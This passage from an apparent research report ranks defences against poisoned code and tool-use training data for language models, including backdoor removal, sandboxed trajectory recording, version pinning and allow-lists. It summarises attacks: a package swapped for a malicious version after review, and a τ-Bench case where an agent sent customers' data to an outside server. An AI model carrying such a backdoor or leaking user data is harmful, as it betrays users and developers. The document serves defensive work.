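Unlearning would take far fewer resources if it worked, but according to Jha and colleagues, no scalable method can remove one specific programming behaviour without harming the model's general coding ability. They also describe CleanGen, which compares the model's next word with a second model's prediction and suppresses suspicious differences. The second model must be free of the same backdoor, which is hard to guarantee if both developers trained on the same public corpus.

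Prevention is therefore valuable even when it is imprecise. Discarding a million doubtful files before training does very little harm compared with training on them and later finding that 250 were poisoned.

### Protecting tool-use data

Developers have more control over tool-use data because they run the tools themselves. They can record each trajectory in an isolated container with fake passwords and customer details, and log all network traffic. If a tool sends a fake password to an unknown server, the developer can discard every trajectory that involves that tool. Researchers test suspicious agent skills this way, and the method doesn't require a model to judge whether text looks harmful.

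The container protects the developer's computers, but it protects the dataset only if someone acts on the logs. It also does not catch tools that do nothing suspicious during recording.

Pinning a package's version protects against many later changes. In January 2026, researchers at SafeDep demonstrated an attack on a script that names a Python package without specifying a version. When a reviewer reads the script, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, and the next run installs it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* observes that a review can't detect this attack, because nothing is malicious yet, but that pinned versions and lock files would prevent it with almost no effort.

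A developer can pin an MCP server by downloading a particular version and running it locally. That isn't possible with a remote server. The developer can hash the remote server's tool descriptions and stop recording if they change, but the server's behaviour can also change while the descriptions stay the same.

Reviewing the recorded actions is the last chance to catch a problem before training. General guardrail models are poor at this, but simpler rules might do better. In the τ-Bench attack, the agent sent customers' data to an outside server, so a list of permitted destinations for each task should have caught it. Nobody has published a test of such a list on poisoned trajectories, and it wouldn't help if the agent did harm with a permitted tool, such as by emailing the wrong person.

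Human review is also more practical here than for source code. Toucan contains 1.5 million trajectories but only 495 servers. At ten minutes each, one person could read every server's tool descriptions in about two weeks, then check a few trajectories from any server that looked odd.

### Ranking the measures

| Rank | Measure | Carries over? | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hashes, lock files and pinned versions | Fully | Strong: they detect any later change | Preserve poison that was there at the start |
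| 2 | Holding data and rechecking the source | Partly | Good removal data from PyPI, but no trial on a corpus | Miss files that nobody reports |
| 3 | Matching advisories to files | Partly | Measured coverage of the feeds | Finds only known, exact copies |
| 4 | Malware scanning | Partly | Many tests on packages | Poison needn't resemble malware |
| 5 | Quarantine | Partly | Accurate on PyPI | Few people report poisoned data |
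| 6 | Account security and attestations | Partly | Little measurement of their effect | Attackers can sign their own files |
| 7 | Recall after release | No | LAION-5B is a failed example | No record of which models used the data |

The ranking reflects the strength of the evidence for each measure, so the top measures may not be the ones that stop the most dangerous attacks. The top three mainly protect against files that change, disappear or appear in an advisory. A patient attacker who publishes readable, insecure code under a new account would get past all three. The best available tool against that attacker is probably a static analyser such as Semgrep, which found about 60% of the planted flaws in a small test but would also flag millions of harmless files in a large corpus.

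A builder with little money should start by publishing hashes and rechecking every source just before training, since neither requires anyone to recognize poisoned data. For tool-use data, running pinned servers in isolated containers is also cheap. Better detectors would help more against careful poisoning, but developers will need to test them on planted security flaws, because how well a detector catches credential stealers is little guide to how well it would catch those flaws.
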